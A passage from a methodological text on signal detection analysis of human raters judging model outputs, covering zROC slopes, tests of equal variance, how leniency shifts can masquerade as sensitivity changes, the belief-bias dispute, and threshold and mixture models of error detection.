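As a shortcut, many papers fit an ordinary regression line to the zROC points. For the 400-rating table, this gives a slope of 1.28, close to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.26. The agreement is lucky, because ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally precise, with no error in z(F), but the points share ratings, both rates have sampling error, and points with rates near 0 or 1 are far noisier than those in the middle.

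Changing a single rating can move the regression slope more than the maximum-likelihood slope. If the one correct output rated 1 had been rated 2, the regression slope would rise from 1.28 to 1.37 or 1.49, depending on the correction for a hit rate of 1. The maximum-likelihood slope, which needs no correction, would rise only from 1.26 to 1.31.

The regression slope can be badly wrong in small samples. Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Greater target or lure variability?*, report a participant in a memory experiment with a slope of 5.42. This person's false-alarm rates differed by only 0.007 between the strictest and most lenient cut-offs, so almost any change in hit rate would have produced a steep slope. That one value raised the group's average slope above 1, and without it the average was 0.98.

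### Testing equal variance

The number of rating levels a study needs depends on how many parameters the model has. A scale with k levels gives k − 1 ROC points, and each point consists of two observed rates, for a total of 2k − 2. The unequal-variance model estimates k − 1 criteria plus μ and σ, which leaves k − 3 degrees of freedom. The equal-variance model does not estimate σ, so it leaves k − 2.

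| Rating levels | Degrees of freedom, equal variance | Degrees of freedom, unequal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none; μ and σ can't both be estimated |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

Three levels are thus enough to estimate the slope and to test whether it is 1. Testing whether the unequal-variance model itself is wrong requires at least four levels, because three give only two points, and a straight line fits any two points exactly.

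The test of equal variance compares two fits to the same ratings, one with the slope free and one with the slope held at 1. One measure of misfit is G², twice the sum of observed × log(observed/expected) over all the cells of the table, which is zero if the model reproduces the counts exactly. Freeing the slope cannot increase G², and if the variances are equal, it will reduce G² by more than 3.84 in about 5% of large samples.

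For the 400-rating table, the best equal-variance fit has a d′ of 1.12 and a G² of 4.7. The 5% limit for three degrees of freedom is 7.8, so a researcher who checked only overall fit would keep the equal-variance model. The unequal-variance fit has a G² of less than 0.1. The reduction of 4.6 is above 3.84, the 5% limit for one degree of freedom, so the direct comparison rejects equal variance (p ≈ 0.03). The direct comparison is more powerful because it tests for one particular kind of misfit, whereas the overall test covers every way the counts could differ from the prediction.

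Here, 400 ratings are barely enough to reject equal variance. The standard error of the slope is about 0.13, and with half as many ratings in the same proportions, the reduction in G² would be 2.3, which is not significant. A study with 30 or 40 outputs per rater will rarely reject equal variance for any one rater, and failing to reject it is very weak evidence that the variances are equal.

Ratings from the same rater or of the same output are not independent, so pooling the raters is a flawed remedy. Someone who is harsh on one output will tend to be harsh on the next, and if one rater misjudges an output, others will tend to misjudge it too. In *Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects*, Pratte, Rouder and Morey (2010) analyse a memory experiment with 97 people and 480 words. The 95% interval for d′ was 0.05 wide when they pooled the data, and 0.28 wide when they fitted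 a hierarchical model, in which each person and each word has its own effect. A likelihood-ratio test on pooled ratings overstates certainty in the same way. Since the unequal-variance model is a form of regression, effects for raters and outputs are easy to add in principle, and a study with many raters and few ratings from each should include them.

### Slopes in memory and perception

Measured slopes vary a good deal between tasks. Swets collected ROC curves from psychology experiments and from fields such as medical imaging, weather forecasting and lie detection. Almost all were close to straight lines in z-scores, with slopes between 0.5 and 1.5. A 1963 experiment provides a useful check on the method. Observers saw a dot on a card and judged which of two distributions it had come from. The experimenter had given the distributions equal variance, and the observers' slopes were about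 1.05.

The slope is usually below 1 when nobody controls the evidence. In recognition memory a typical value is 0.80, meaning that impressions of studied items vary about 25% more than impressions of new ones. Chen, Heathcote and colleagues had 67 people rate their memory for words and for computer-generated faces, with 768 trials of each kind per person. The mean slope was 0.68 for words and 0.88 for faces, and individual slopes had standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.14 respectively. Some of that variation must be noise, but it still suggests that one slope won't fit everyone. But an earlier experiment on short-term memory for striped patterns found slopes of 1.1 to 1.3, and studies of eyewitness line-ups have also found more variability for the innocent faces than for the culprit's.

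Detection tasks show stronger asymmetry. In the 11 datasets of Miyoshi and colleagues, σ averaged 1.52, a slope of about 0.66. Some of the largest estimates came from two datasets in which the experimenters kept adjusting the difficulty, so each person had a mix of easier and harder trials. The slope is harder to measure than sensitivity. Across individuals, estimates of σ from confidence and from response times correlated at only 0.45, about half the correlation for d_a.

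The same people can have slopes below 1 in one condition and above 1 in another. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, asked 35 students to spot pictures of animals in a rapid stream of images and to answer on an eight-point scale. In some trials the picture of the animal was partly scrambled, and in others it was clear but came a quarter of a second after another target, when attention tends to lapse. Accuracy was about 70% in both conditions. For the scrambled animals, the mean slope was 0.87, and the likelihood-ratio test rejected equal variance for 17 of the 35 students. For the clear ones, the mean slope was 1.11, and the test rejected equal variance for 12.

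So two conditions with the same accuracy can differ in slope, depending on what makes the targets hard to spot. This matters when comparing raters' judgements of two models, because the models' mistakes may be equally hard to notice for different reasons. Kellij and colleagues say they can't rule out noisy confidence ratings as the source of the asymmetry.

### Slopes for language models' own confidence

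The measurements closest to ratings of model outputs are of a model's confidence in its own answers. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave factual questions to three small language models: instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, and a base version of Llama 3. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. In this set-up, every answer counts as one the model judged correct, so the type 1 and type 2 curves are identical.

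Cacioli sorted the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width and found regression slopes below 1, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84, in all 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its words). The instruction-tuned models had the lowest slopes. Cacioli concludes that models' confidence varies more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and that instruction tuning increases this difference.

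That conclusion looks doubtful because the slopes depend heavily on how they are calculated. The same paper also reports maximum-likelihood estimates. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), reanalyses the same answers in eight bins with about the same number of answers in each, and corrects the automatic marking. The table gives the slopes for one set of trivia questions at a temperature of 1.

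| Model | 20 equal-width bins, regression | 20 equal-width bins, maximum likelihood | 8 equal-count bins, regression | 8 equal-count bins, regression, corrected marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, tuned | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral, tuned | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

For the base model, the regression through 20 bins and the other three analyses disagree about which kind of answer varies more. The first paper attributes the gap between regression and maximum likelihood to evidence that isn't quite normal, especially in the tuned models, but the gap is in fact widest for the base model. A simpler explanation is that many equal-width bins are nearly empty. The points at the ends of the curve then rest on a handful of answers, and regression gives them as much weight as all the others. For Mistral, though, even maximum likelihood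 gives a different slope once the bins change. Cacioli did find that equal-count bins shifted Mistral's d_a by 0.45 on average, and warned readers about it. (The formula for d_a in that paper, as printed, multiplies the hit term by s. This is right only if s is the reciprocal of the slope.)

Marking errors can also change the slope. The original marking program missed correct answers that came inside a longer sentence, and some models are wordier than others. In a check against human markers, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. On a second set of questions, correcting the marking alone changed Mistral's slope from 0.64 to 0.87. Studies of human raters can have the same problem if their answer key is faulty. If weak tests pass a broken program, it is counted as correct, and the low ratings it rightly gets make the correct outputs look more varied than they are.

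In both of the better analyses, the base version of Llama 3 still has a slope above 1 and the tuned version has a slope slightly below 1. This is weak evidence that training can change the shape of the curve as well as its height, because it comes from one pair of small models and log-probability measures fluency as much as belief.

### What makes the variances unequal

Variety among the items is the simplest cause of a wide distribution. *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory* gives the rule for an experiment in which listeners detect a change in a tone: the total variance for changed tones is the variance for a single kind of change plus the variance between kinds, such as rises and falls. (The same paper goes on to question whether this explains its own results.)

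Pratte and colleagues work through an example in which half the studied words are hard to recognise, with a d′ of 1, and half are easy, with a d′ of 3. Every word follows the equal-variance model exactly. But a researcher who averages over the words gets an asymmetric curve with a σ of 1.39, because the variance between easy and hard words adds to the ordinary noise for studied words.

This raised the possibility that the asymmetry in memory research was entirely an artefact of averaging. The experiment with 97 people and 480 words tested this, and the asymmetry remained. With separate effects for every person and word, σ was 1.36, and pooling all the data lowered it slightly, to 1.26. Averaging distorted σ only slightly because the words varied about as much when new as when old.

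That reassurance doesn't carry over to model outputs. In a memory experiment, each word is old for some people and new for others, so we'd expect the two classes to be similarly varied. A program is correct or incorrect for every rater, so the incorrect programs may be more or less varied than the correct ones. But researchers who study model outputs have less reason to treat this variety as a nuisance than memory researchers, who want to describe what happens when one person sees one word. A mix of blatant and subtle mistakes is a property of the model, so the raters' curve should reflect it.

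Memory researchers have also proposed that studying a list adds a different amount of strength to each word. Because the words already vary in strength before study, this makes old words more variable than new ones. In *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, Spanton and Berry (2020) tried to make the added strength more variable by varying study times, distractions or how common the words were, and found no evidence for this account. In their 2022 follow-up, σ depended mainly on the average strength of the memories, although they also found some effect of variety among the words in one of the two experiments. Miyoshi and colleagues suggest something similar for perception, since the firing of nerve cells becomes more variable as it becomes more intense.

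In an earlier, flawed test of the added-strength idea, Koen and Yonelinas mixed words shown for one second with words shown for four. They expected the mixture to be more variable and the slope to fall, but the slope didn't fall. Jang, Mickes and Wixted (2012), in *Three Tests and Three Corrections*, replied that the mixture was hardly more variable than its parts. The component distributions had standard deviations of 1.39 and 1.41, and because their means were only about half a unit apart, the mixture's was 1.42. They also constructed a mixture with a standard deviation of 1.30 whose slope was close to 1, although the formula gives 0.77. A mixture of normal distributions isn't normal, so its zROC isn't quite straight, and the fitted slope depends on which part of the curve the ratings cover.

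Asymmetry may also reflect better information rather than extra noise. Dobbins (2023), in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, tested this by having people pick the one new word out of three. If old words produce noisier impressions, people with more asymmetric curves should do worse, since a noisy old word will sometimes look newer than the new one. If the asymmetry comes from old words that people definitely remember, the same people should do better, because they can rule those words out. Two experiments supported the second prediction. A rater who finds a conclusive bug is in a similar position to someone who definitely remembers a word, and threshold and mixture models describe that case directly.

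The slope alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Koen and colleagues warn that a fitted parameter describes the shape of a curve and does not confirm that any particular mental process produced it. For many purposes, a researcher can still use d_a to summarise the curve without knowing why the variances differ, as long as the line fits.

### What slope to expect from raters of model outputs

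Nobody seems to have published a zROC slope for people judging whether model outputs are correct, so any expected slope has to be inferred from other tasks.

One reason to expect a slope above 1 is that mistakes vary in how easy they are to spot. Some programs crash at once, while others fail only on an input that few people would think to try. If correct programs all look reasonably sound, incorrect ones will vary more in how sound they look. Reversing the example from Pratte and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half the mistakes look on average one standard deviation worse than correct outputs, the other half look three standard deviations worse, and the noise is the same for all outputs. The slope would then be about 1.39.

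Detection experiments also suggest that incorrect outputs should vary more when a rater is hunting for bugs. The class that contains the signal is usually the more variable one in those experiments, and for this rater the signal is the bug. A slope of 0.66 with the target on the vertical axis becomes 1.52 when the axes are swapped, as they are for a rater who approves correct outputs.

But a rater checking a factual answer may look for a source that confirms it rather than for errors, and then correctness is the signal. Some correct answers will have clear confirmation and others none, while incorrect answers will mostly lack it. That would make the correct outputs more variable and push the slope below 1. Correct outputs can also vary widely in how correct they look. A short, familiar solution looks correct immediately, while an unusual one may look wrong to anyone who doesn't follow the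 reasoning.

A slope above 1 seems more likely for programs and other work in which raters search for flaws, at least when the model still makes many obvious mistakes. For factual answers, the slope could be above or below 1. These expectations are weak, so a study should measure the slope rather than borrow the 0.80 found in memory research, which might be on the wrong side of 1.

Training on human approval could also change the slope. Raters penalise blatant mistakes most reliably, so these should disappear first, leaving mistakes that are more convincing and more alike. In the example above, removing the blatant half would lower the slope from 1.39 to 1. A d′ from a single cut-off would then be biased differently before and after training, so researchers need enough ratings in each training condition to estimate its slope separately.

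## How a change in leniency can look like a change in d′

A d′ calculated from a single cut-off depends on where the cut-off lies, unless the slope is 1. In the unequal-variance model with slope s, a criterion at k gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = s(μ − k). Subtracting the first from the second gives

d′ = μs + k(1 − s)

Only the second term, (1 − s)k, depends on the criterion k. It is zero when the slope s is 1, but at any other slope d′ changes whenever the criterion moves. If the slope is below 1, a rater who becomes more lenient gets a lower d′, because k falls and 1 − s is positive. The same shift raises d′ if the slope is above 1.

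This is why d′ rose from 0.93 to 1.58 across the cut-offs of the 400-rating table. The model for that table has a slope of 1.25 and criteria of 1.25, 0.5, −0.25 and −1, for which the formula gives d′ values of 0.94, 1.13, 1.31 and 1.50. A yes/no study of this rater would have produced only one d′, and slightly different instructions could have changed its value.

### Two shifts with sensitivity held fixed

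Suppose a developer compares outputs from before and after training, and training doesn't change how well raters separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. In both conditions μ is 1 and the slope is the same. But raters are more lenient after training, so their criterion falls from 0.5 to −0.1, which raises F from 31% to 54%. The table shows what a yes/no study would find under three slopes, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

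| Slope | H before | H after | d′ before | d′ after | Right verdicts before | Right verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66% | 81% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 67% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 86% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69% | 66% |
| 1.25 | 73% | 92% | 1.13 | 1.28 | 71% | 69% |

With a slope of 0.8, d′ falls from 0.90 to 0.78, and the developer would conclude that the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. With a slope of 1.25, d′ rises from 1.13 to 1.28, and raters seem to have improved. The developer can't detect the error from the yes/no data, because those data aren't enough to test the equal-variance assumption.

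A slope above 1, which seems likely when raters look for bugs, could also hide a real loss of sensitivity. If training reduced μ from 1 to 0.88 while the criterion fell as before, d′ would be 1.13 in both conditions, and the developer would report that sensitivity had not changed.

In detection experiments, where slopes are usually below 1, real data show that d′ depends on leniency. In the 11 datasets that Miyoshi and colleagues reanalysed, d′ exceeded the d_a estimated from confidence ratings by a larger amount in people with stricter criteria. The correlation between the criterion c and this excess averaged 0.59. Sampling error may account for part of the correlation, since an unusually low false-alarm rate F raises both c and d′.

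The problem is most serious when sensitivity is low. With a μ of 0.5 and a σ of 1.5, d′ is 0.67 at a criterion of 1 but zero at a criterion of −1, where the ROC curve crosses the diagonal. A researcher testing whether d′ is above zero could conclude that a lenient rater detected nothing, even though the same rater would have a positive d′ with a stricter criterion.

### Percent correct and H − F

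Researchers who distrust the assumptions behind d′ sometimes report percent correct or H − F instead, but anyone who uses these to measure sensitivity also assumes something about how H and F change together. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, the share of right verdicts is ½ + ½(H − F), so the two measures rest on the same assumption. Points with the same H − F lie on a straight line with a slope of 1 on the ordinary ROC axes, so H − F is independent of leniency only if extra leniency always adds as many percentage points to H as to F.

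*Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity* (Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues, 2018) traces this assumption to a threshold model. In that model, a rater either detects whether an output is correct or guesses, and is equally likely to detect correct and incorrect outputs. Brady and colleagues likewise note that percent correct is valid only if memory is all-or-none, although the measure seems free of theory.

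If the evidence is normally distributed instead, percent correct changes with leniency even when the variances are equal. Percent correct falls in all three rows of the table, including the middle one, where d′ is right. In the bottom row, d′ rises while percent correct falls, so the developer could wrongly claim either an improvement or a decline. If the raters had started out too strict, greater leniency would have raised percent correct.

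Percent correct can also mislead when leniency stays the same. Rhodes and colleagues show that comparisons between groups are at risk whenever the groups start with different sensitivity. Suppose training lowers d′ by 0.5 for both expert and novice raters, the variances are equal, and nobody leans towards approval or rejection. If the experts' d′ falls from 2.5 to 2, their percent correct falls from 89% to 84%. If the novices' d′ falls from 1 to 0.5, their percent correct falls from 69% to 60%. Judged by percent correct, training seems to harm novices nearly twice as much as experts, although d′ falls by the same amount in both groups.

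Another common measure, A′, estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point. Rhodes and colleagues explain that it implies evidence distributions whose shape changes with sensitivity, which no current theory of recognition or detection proposes. Many researchers adopted A′ because they mistakenly thought it made no assumptions about the evidence.

### Why more data make the false finding more certain

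In *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008) simulated experiments to estimate how often these measures show a difference in sensitivity that doesn't exist. Each experiment had two conditions in which people had the same sensitivity but different criteria. They drew the evidence from normal distributions with equal or unequal variances, or from rectangular distributions, which correspond to a threshold model. They also varied the distance between the distributions, the position of the criteria, the number of people and the number of trials.

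For each simulated person, they calculated d′, A′, percent correct and gamma (a measure of rank association) in both conditions, then compared the conditions with a paired t-test. Because sensitivity was the same in both conditions, a valid measure should have produced a significant difference in about 5% of experiments.

d′ met that standard when the distributions were normal with equal variances, and percent correct met it when they were rectangular. When the measure didn't match the distributions, the rate of false findings was typically above 20%, and it reached 100% in some of the larger experiments. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, later replicated this pattern. A′ had high error rates whatever the distributions. In an earlier simulation by Schooler and Shiffrin, which used equal-variance normal evidence, H − F produced up to 34% false findings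 when the criteria differed but only about 5% when they didn't.

Rotello, Masson and Verde also simulated conditions that differed in sensitivity but not in leniency, and all the measures detected the difference fairly well. The choice of measure therefore matters most when leniency may have changed, which can't be ruled out in advance in a study of training on approval.

Larger experiments did worse because the difference in d′ was real. When leniency changes and the slope isn't 1, the average d′ differs between the conditions even if sensitivity is the same. A larger study measures this difference more precisely, so it is more likely to find it significant. The mistake is to read it as a difference in sensitivity. Ordinary false positives come from sampling error, so their rate stays at 5% however large the study is, and a replication will usually fail to reproduce them.

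In the first row of the table, leniency lowers d′ by 0.12. Suppose the change in d′ has a standard deviation of 0.4 across raters, including the noise from judging a limited number of outputs. With 20 raters, the standard error is 0.09, and a t-test will be significant about 25% of the time, falsely suggesting a change in sensitivity. With 100 raters, the standard error is 0.04, and this happens 84% of the time. With 400 raters, it is almost certain. Having each rater judge more outputs also makes the false finding more likely, because it reduces the noise in each rater's d′.

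Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2014), in *When more data steer us wrong*, argue that whole fields have reached wrong conclusions in this way. One of their examples is the police line-up. A review of 72 tests with 13,143 witnesses found a higher ratio of correct to false identifications when witnesses saw the faces one at a time rather than all together, and about a third of US police precincts adopted the one-at-a-time procedure. Four studies with 5,411 people in total then compared the procedures using ROC curves, and all four found evidence that the one-at-a-time procedure was less accurate. It had a higher ratio because witnesses were less willing to pick anyone. Researchers have similarly questioned whether training people to spot false news improves their judgement or just makes them more sceptical.

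### The dispute over belief bias

Of the examples in Rotello, Heit and Dubé, belief bias most resembles rating model outputs. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In a typical experiment, people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For instance, the premises that all flowers have petals and that all roses have petals don't imply that all roses are flowers, but many people accept the argument because the conclusion is true. Accepting a valid argument is a hit, and accepting an invalid one is a false alarm.

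In one experiment by Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), people accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when the conclusions were unbelievable. H − F is 0.25 for believable conclusions and 0.36 for unbelievable ones. For about 30 years, researchers had taken differences like this to mean that people reason better when they doubt the conclusion. They proposed several theories to explain why, for example that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and examine only the unbelievable ones.

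Dube and colleagues drew ROC curves from confidence ratings collected in three experiments. The curves were bowed, so H − F was the wrong measure. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on roughly the same curve, with the believable ones further towards the lenient end. Dube and colleagues concluded that believability makes people more willing to accept an argument but doesn't affect how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

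d′ alone would not have led them to that conclusion. The acceptance rates give a d′ of 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones, so people still seem to reason better about the unbelievable ones. But a line through the two points in z-scores has a slope of 0.82. If that is the true slope, sensitivity is identical in the two conditions, and the whole difference in d′ comes from leniency.

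Klauer and Kellen (2011) disagreed, arguing that belief bias involves more than leniency. They reanalysed the new data along with older data, and argued that the ROC curve is straight when people give plain verdicts of "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most earlier studies. They also found that a threshold model by Klauer, Musch and Naumer fitted the old data significantly better than the signal detection model, and the new data somewhat better.

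Klauer and Kellen also pointed out that overlapping curves don't prove that people change their criterion. A believable conclusion might make valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount while the criterion stays fixed, which would produce the same ROC points. Memory experiments give this explanation some support, because they suggest that people often don't adjust their criterion from one item to the next.

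Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations. In one experiment, 38 students judged a mixture of arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. In another, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if believability changes how strong arguments seem, each group should set its criterion relative to the arguments it sees, so the two groups should have similar hit and false-alarm rates. But belief bias was equivalent in the two experiments.

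In both experiments, the gap in raw acceptance rates between valid and invalid arguments was again larger when the conclusions were unbelievable. Under a traditional analysis, this would have counted as better reasoning. Stephens and colleagues instead used a model in which people first give a verdict and then judge their confidence from a noisier version of the same evidence. They attributed the effect to leniency. Their later journal article, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019), defends that view.

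The comparison between groups is less decisive than it seems because it assumes that people who see only believable conclusions will adapt their standard to them. If they bring a fixed standard from everyday life, stronger-seeming arguments would increase acceptance in that group too. Which explanation is correct hardly matters for measuring sensitivity, because both leave the overlap between valid and invalid arguments unchanged.

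Other evidence suggests that believability sometimes affects accuracy. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that it affected accuracy for complex arguments but not for simple ones. A review of their results in *The neural correlates of belief bias* also lists higher cognitive ability and unlimited time as conditions under which the effect appears. An average over all participants could easily miss such an effect.

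The broadest test so far is a hierarchical Bayesian meta-analysis of 22 studies with confidence ratings and 993 participants. Its model included separate effects for studies, people and types of argument. Believability had no general effect on how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, although the effect varied with reasoning ability. A new experiment in which people picked an argument from several alternatives also supported the finding of no general effect.

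Dube and colleagues had found asymmetric curves, which counted against using d′. In the meta-analysis, however, the curves weren't systematically asymmetric once the model accounted for differences among people and arguments, so equal variance was a reasonable assumption for this task. Researchers can reanalyse the old yes/no studies with an equal-variance probit regression, as long as it includes effects for people and arguments.

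The evidence now favours the view that believable conclusions mainly make people more lenient, with some effect on accuracy for certain people and problems. The meta-analysis included only studies with confidence ratings, so it doesn't settle Klauer and Kellen's objection about plain verdicts. Its support for equal variance also doesn't carry over to a d′ calculated from raters' pooled verdicts on model outputs, because a mix of blatant and subtle mistakes can make the variances unequal.

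### When d′ from one cut-off is still usable

Researchers who have only yes/no data can estimate how far leniency might have distorted d′. The formula for d′ can be rewritten using c, which they can calculate from H and F:

d′ = 2μ/(1 + σ) + c × 2(1 − s)/(1 + s)

The first term is the distance between the means divided by the average of the two standard deviations. It is within about 5% of d_a for slopes between 0.5 and 1.5, and almost all the curves Swets collected have slopes in that range. The second term is the distortion.

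The distortion is zero when c is zero, which happens when raters approve correct outputs at the same rate as they reject incorrect ones. If c is near zero, d′ is close to d_a whatever the slope, so researchers can compare two such d′ values even if the slopes differ. If c is the same in both conditions but not zero, the distortion cancels out of the comparison only if the slope is also the same. A non-significant difference in c doesn't show that leniency was equal, especially in a small study, so researchers should look at the size of the difference and its confidence interval.

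If c has changed, the formula gives limits on the error. The multiplier of c is 0.67 for a slope of 0.5 and −0.40 for a slope of 1.5, so if c falls by 0.5 and the slope stays the same, leniency alone could lower d′ by up to 0.33 or raise it by up to 0.20. Leniency could not explain a drop in d′ of 0.6, but it could explain a drop of 0.1. If the slope may have changed as well, the limits are wider, and researchers have to calculate the distortion separately for each condition.

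The belief-bias data fail this test. In those data, c falls from 0 for unbelievable conclusions to −0.68 for believable ones. That shift could change d′ by anything from −0.45 to +0.27, a range that includes the observed change of −0.13.

If H falls and F rises by more than sampling error would explain, something other than leniency must have changed, because a shift in leniency moves both rates in the same direction. This is true whatever the slope.

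Researchers planning a new study can also use a task where the equal-variance assumption is safer. Miyoshi and colleagues recommend d_a when people say whether something is present, but consider d′ less problematic when they choose between two alternatives, because comparing them tends to cancel the difference in variance. Trippas, Verde and Handley applied this idea to arguments in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showing people two at once and asking which was valid. A study of model outputs could show raters a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. A general willingness to approve wouldn't help them choose, but the task differs from ordinary checking, where a rater usually sees a single answer that may be wrong.

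## Threshold and mixture models for raters who find an error or miss it

A reviewer who finds an input that crashes a program knows the program is wrong, while one who tries several inputs and sees no failure has only an impression of whether it is correct. The normal models place both reviewers on one scale of apparent correctness and treat a crash as a very bad impression. Threshold models treat finding the error as a separate state of mind that either occurs or doesn't. Mixture models include that state but also allow graded evidence when a rater finds nothing. *Bridging Consciousness and Cognition in Memory and Perception* describes the same contrast in people comparing two similar photographs, who are sometimes acutely aware of a difference and at other times miss even a pronounced one.

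### Detection and guessing

The best-known threshold model is the two-high-threshold model. A rater recognises a correct output as correct with probability p, and an incorrect output as incorrect with probability q. Otherwise, the rater guesses, and approves with probability g. "High" means detection is never mistaken, so all errors come from guessing.

H = p + (1 − p)g

F = (1 − q)g

Solving the second equation for g and substituting it into the first gives

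H = p + F × (1 − p)/(1 − q)

This is a straight line from (0, p) to (1 − q, 1). A more lenient rater has a higher g and is further up the line. The area under the line is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)/2, because the rater orders a pair of outputs correctly after detecting at least one of them, and otherwise has an even chance of ordering them correctly. If p equals q, the slope is 1 and H − F equals p at any level of leniency, so this is the model that justifies using percent correct.

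The values of p and q depend on the task. Someone who reworks a sum will usually detect both right and wrong answers. Someone who tests a program can prove it wrong with one failure but can't prove it right with a few passes. Suppose two raters test the same programs and find the same errors, with p at 0 and q at 0.4, but differ in how often they approve programs with no visible fault. The rater who approves half of these has an H of 0.50 and an F of 0.30, which gives a d′ of 0.52. The rater who approves 90% of them has an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.54, which gives a d′ of 1.18.

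### Why ratings can curve even if the threshold model is right

The threshold model's prediction of a straight ROC curve applies to yes/no verdicts. With ratings, the shape also depends on which levels raters choose after detecting something. If they always choose the ends of the scale, the curve is straight. But some raters avoid extreme answers, and a rater who has found a bug may still answer "probably incorrect" in case the bug is harmless.

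The table shows the effect on a six-level scale. In both versions, p and q are 0.4, and guesses fall equally often on every level. In the first version, detected correct outputs always get a 6 and detected incorrect outputs always get a 1. In the second, detected correct outputs get a 6, 5 or 4 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and detected incorrect outputs get a 1, 2 or 3 with the same probabilities.

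| Lowest rating that counts as approval | F, end points only | H, end points only | F, spread out | H, spread out | d′, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The first set of points lies on a straight line, while the second bows upwards, with d′ close to 1 at every cut-off. With 200 outputs of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.13 to 0.15, so a researcher would probably accept the equal-variance normal model even though these raters have no graded evidence. A curved rating ROC is therefore weak evidence against a threshold model.

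### Combining detection with an impression

Pure guessing is an implausible description of a careful reviewer who hasn't found a bug. Such a reviewer can still notice that the program handles dates oddly, or that it looks like the work of someone who knew the problem well. In the mixture model, the rater detects an error with probability r and then gives the lowest rating. Otherwise the rater compares an impression with a criterion at k, as in the equal-variance model. Correct outputs contain no error to detect, so

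F = (1 − r)Φ(−k)

H = Φ(μ − k)

where μ is the distance between the average impressions of correct outputs and of incorrect outputs whose errors the rater misses. As the rater becomes more lenient, H approaches 1 but F approaches only 1 − r, because no amount of leniency makes the rater approve a program after seeing it fail. From there the curve runs flat along the top of the graph to (1, 1).

With r = 0.3 and μ = 1, the model gives these points:

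| Criterion k | F | H | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.29 |
| 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1.54 |
| −1.0 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| −1.5 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 2.11 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the rater rates a random correct output higher than a random incorrect one. In 30% of such pairs, the rater has detected the error and always rates the correct output higher. In the other 70%, the rater does so with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. The area is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.83.

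Plotted in z-scores, the curve has a slope close to 1 at the strict end and becomes steeper towards the lenient end. The unequal-variance model would produce a straight line, but the difference is hard to see. A line with a slope of 1.27 through the first four points misses their hit rates by at most one percentage point, and the area under that fitted curve is also 0.83. So a slope above 1, which seems likely when raters look for bugs, could come from outright detection as well as from unequal variance.

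The choice between the two models thus hardly affects the area here, but it can change the explanation of a drop. Suppose that training removes all the errors that raters can detect outright, so r falls from 0.3 to 0 and the area falls from 0.83 to 0.76. At a criterion of 0.5, F rises from 22% to 31% and H stays at 69%. Suppose instead that raters still detect 30% of errors outright, but the other incorrect outputs look 0.43 standard deviations better than before. The area again falls to 0.76, F rises to 33%, and H is still 69%. A yes/no study could not distinguish these cases, though the first might call for better testing tools and the second for teaching raters to read code. Confidence ratings might distinguish them, because a block of outputs with the lowest rating shrinks in the first case and remains in the second.

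### Relatives in memory research and radiology

Memory researchers use a similar mixture to describe two ways of recognising something. Onyper, Zhang and Howard (2009), in *Some-or-none recollection*, give the example of meeting a familiar-looking woman at a checkout. You may recall that she is the mother of a guest at your daughter's birthday party, which is recollection, or you may only feel that you have met her, which is familiarity. In the dual-process model, people recollect an old item with probability R and otherwise rely on graded familiarity:

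H = R + (1 − R)Φ(d′ − k)

F = Φ(−k)

The detectable class here is the old items, because there is no past event to recollect for a new one. The curve starts at a height of R on the left edge. Its slope in z-scores is close to 0 at the strict end and rises to 1 at the lenient end. For a rater who looks for a source that confirms an answer, this version applies as it stands, with R as the chance of finding one. For a rater who looks for errors, the roles are reversed, and rejecting an incorrect output corresponds to recognising an old item. Rewriting the error-detection formula in terms of rejections makes this plain:

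1 − F = r + (1 − r)Φ(k)

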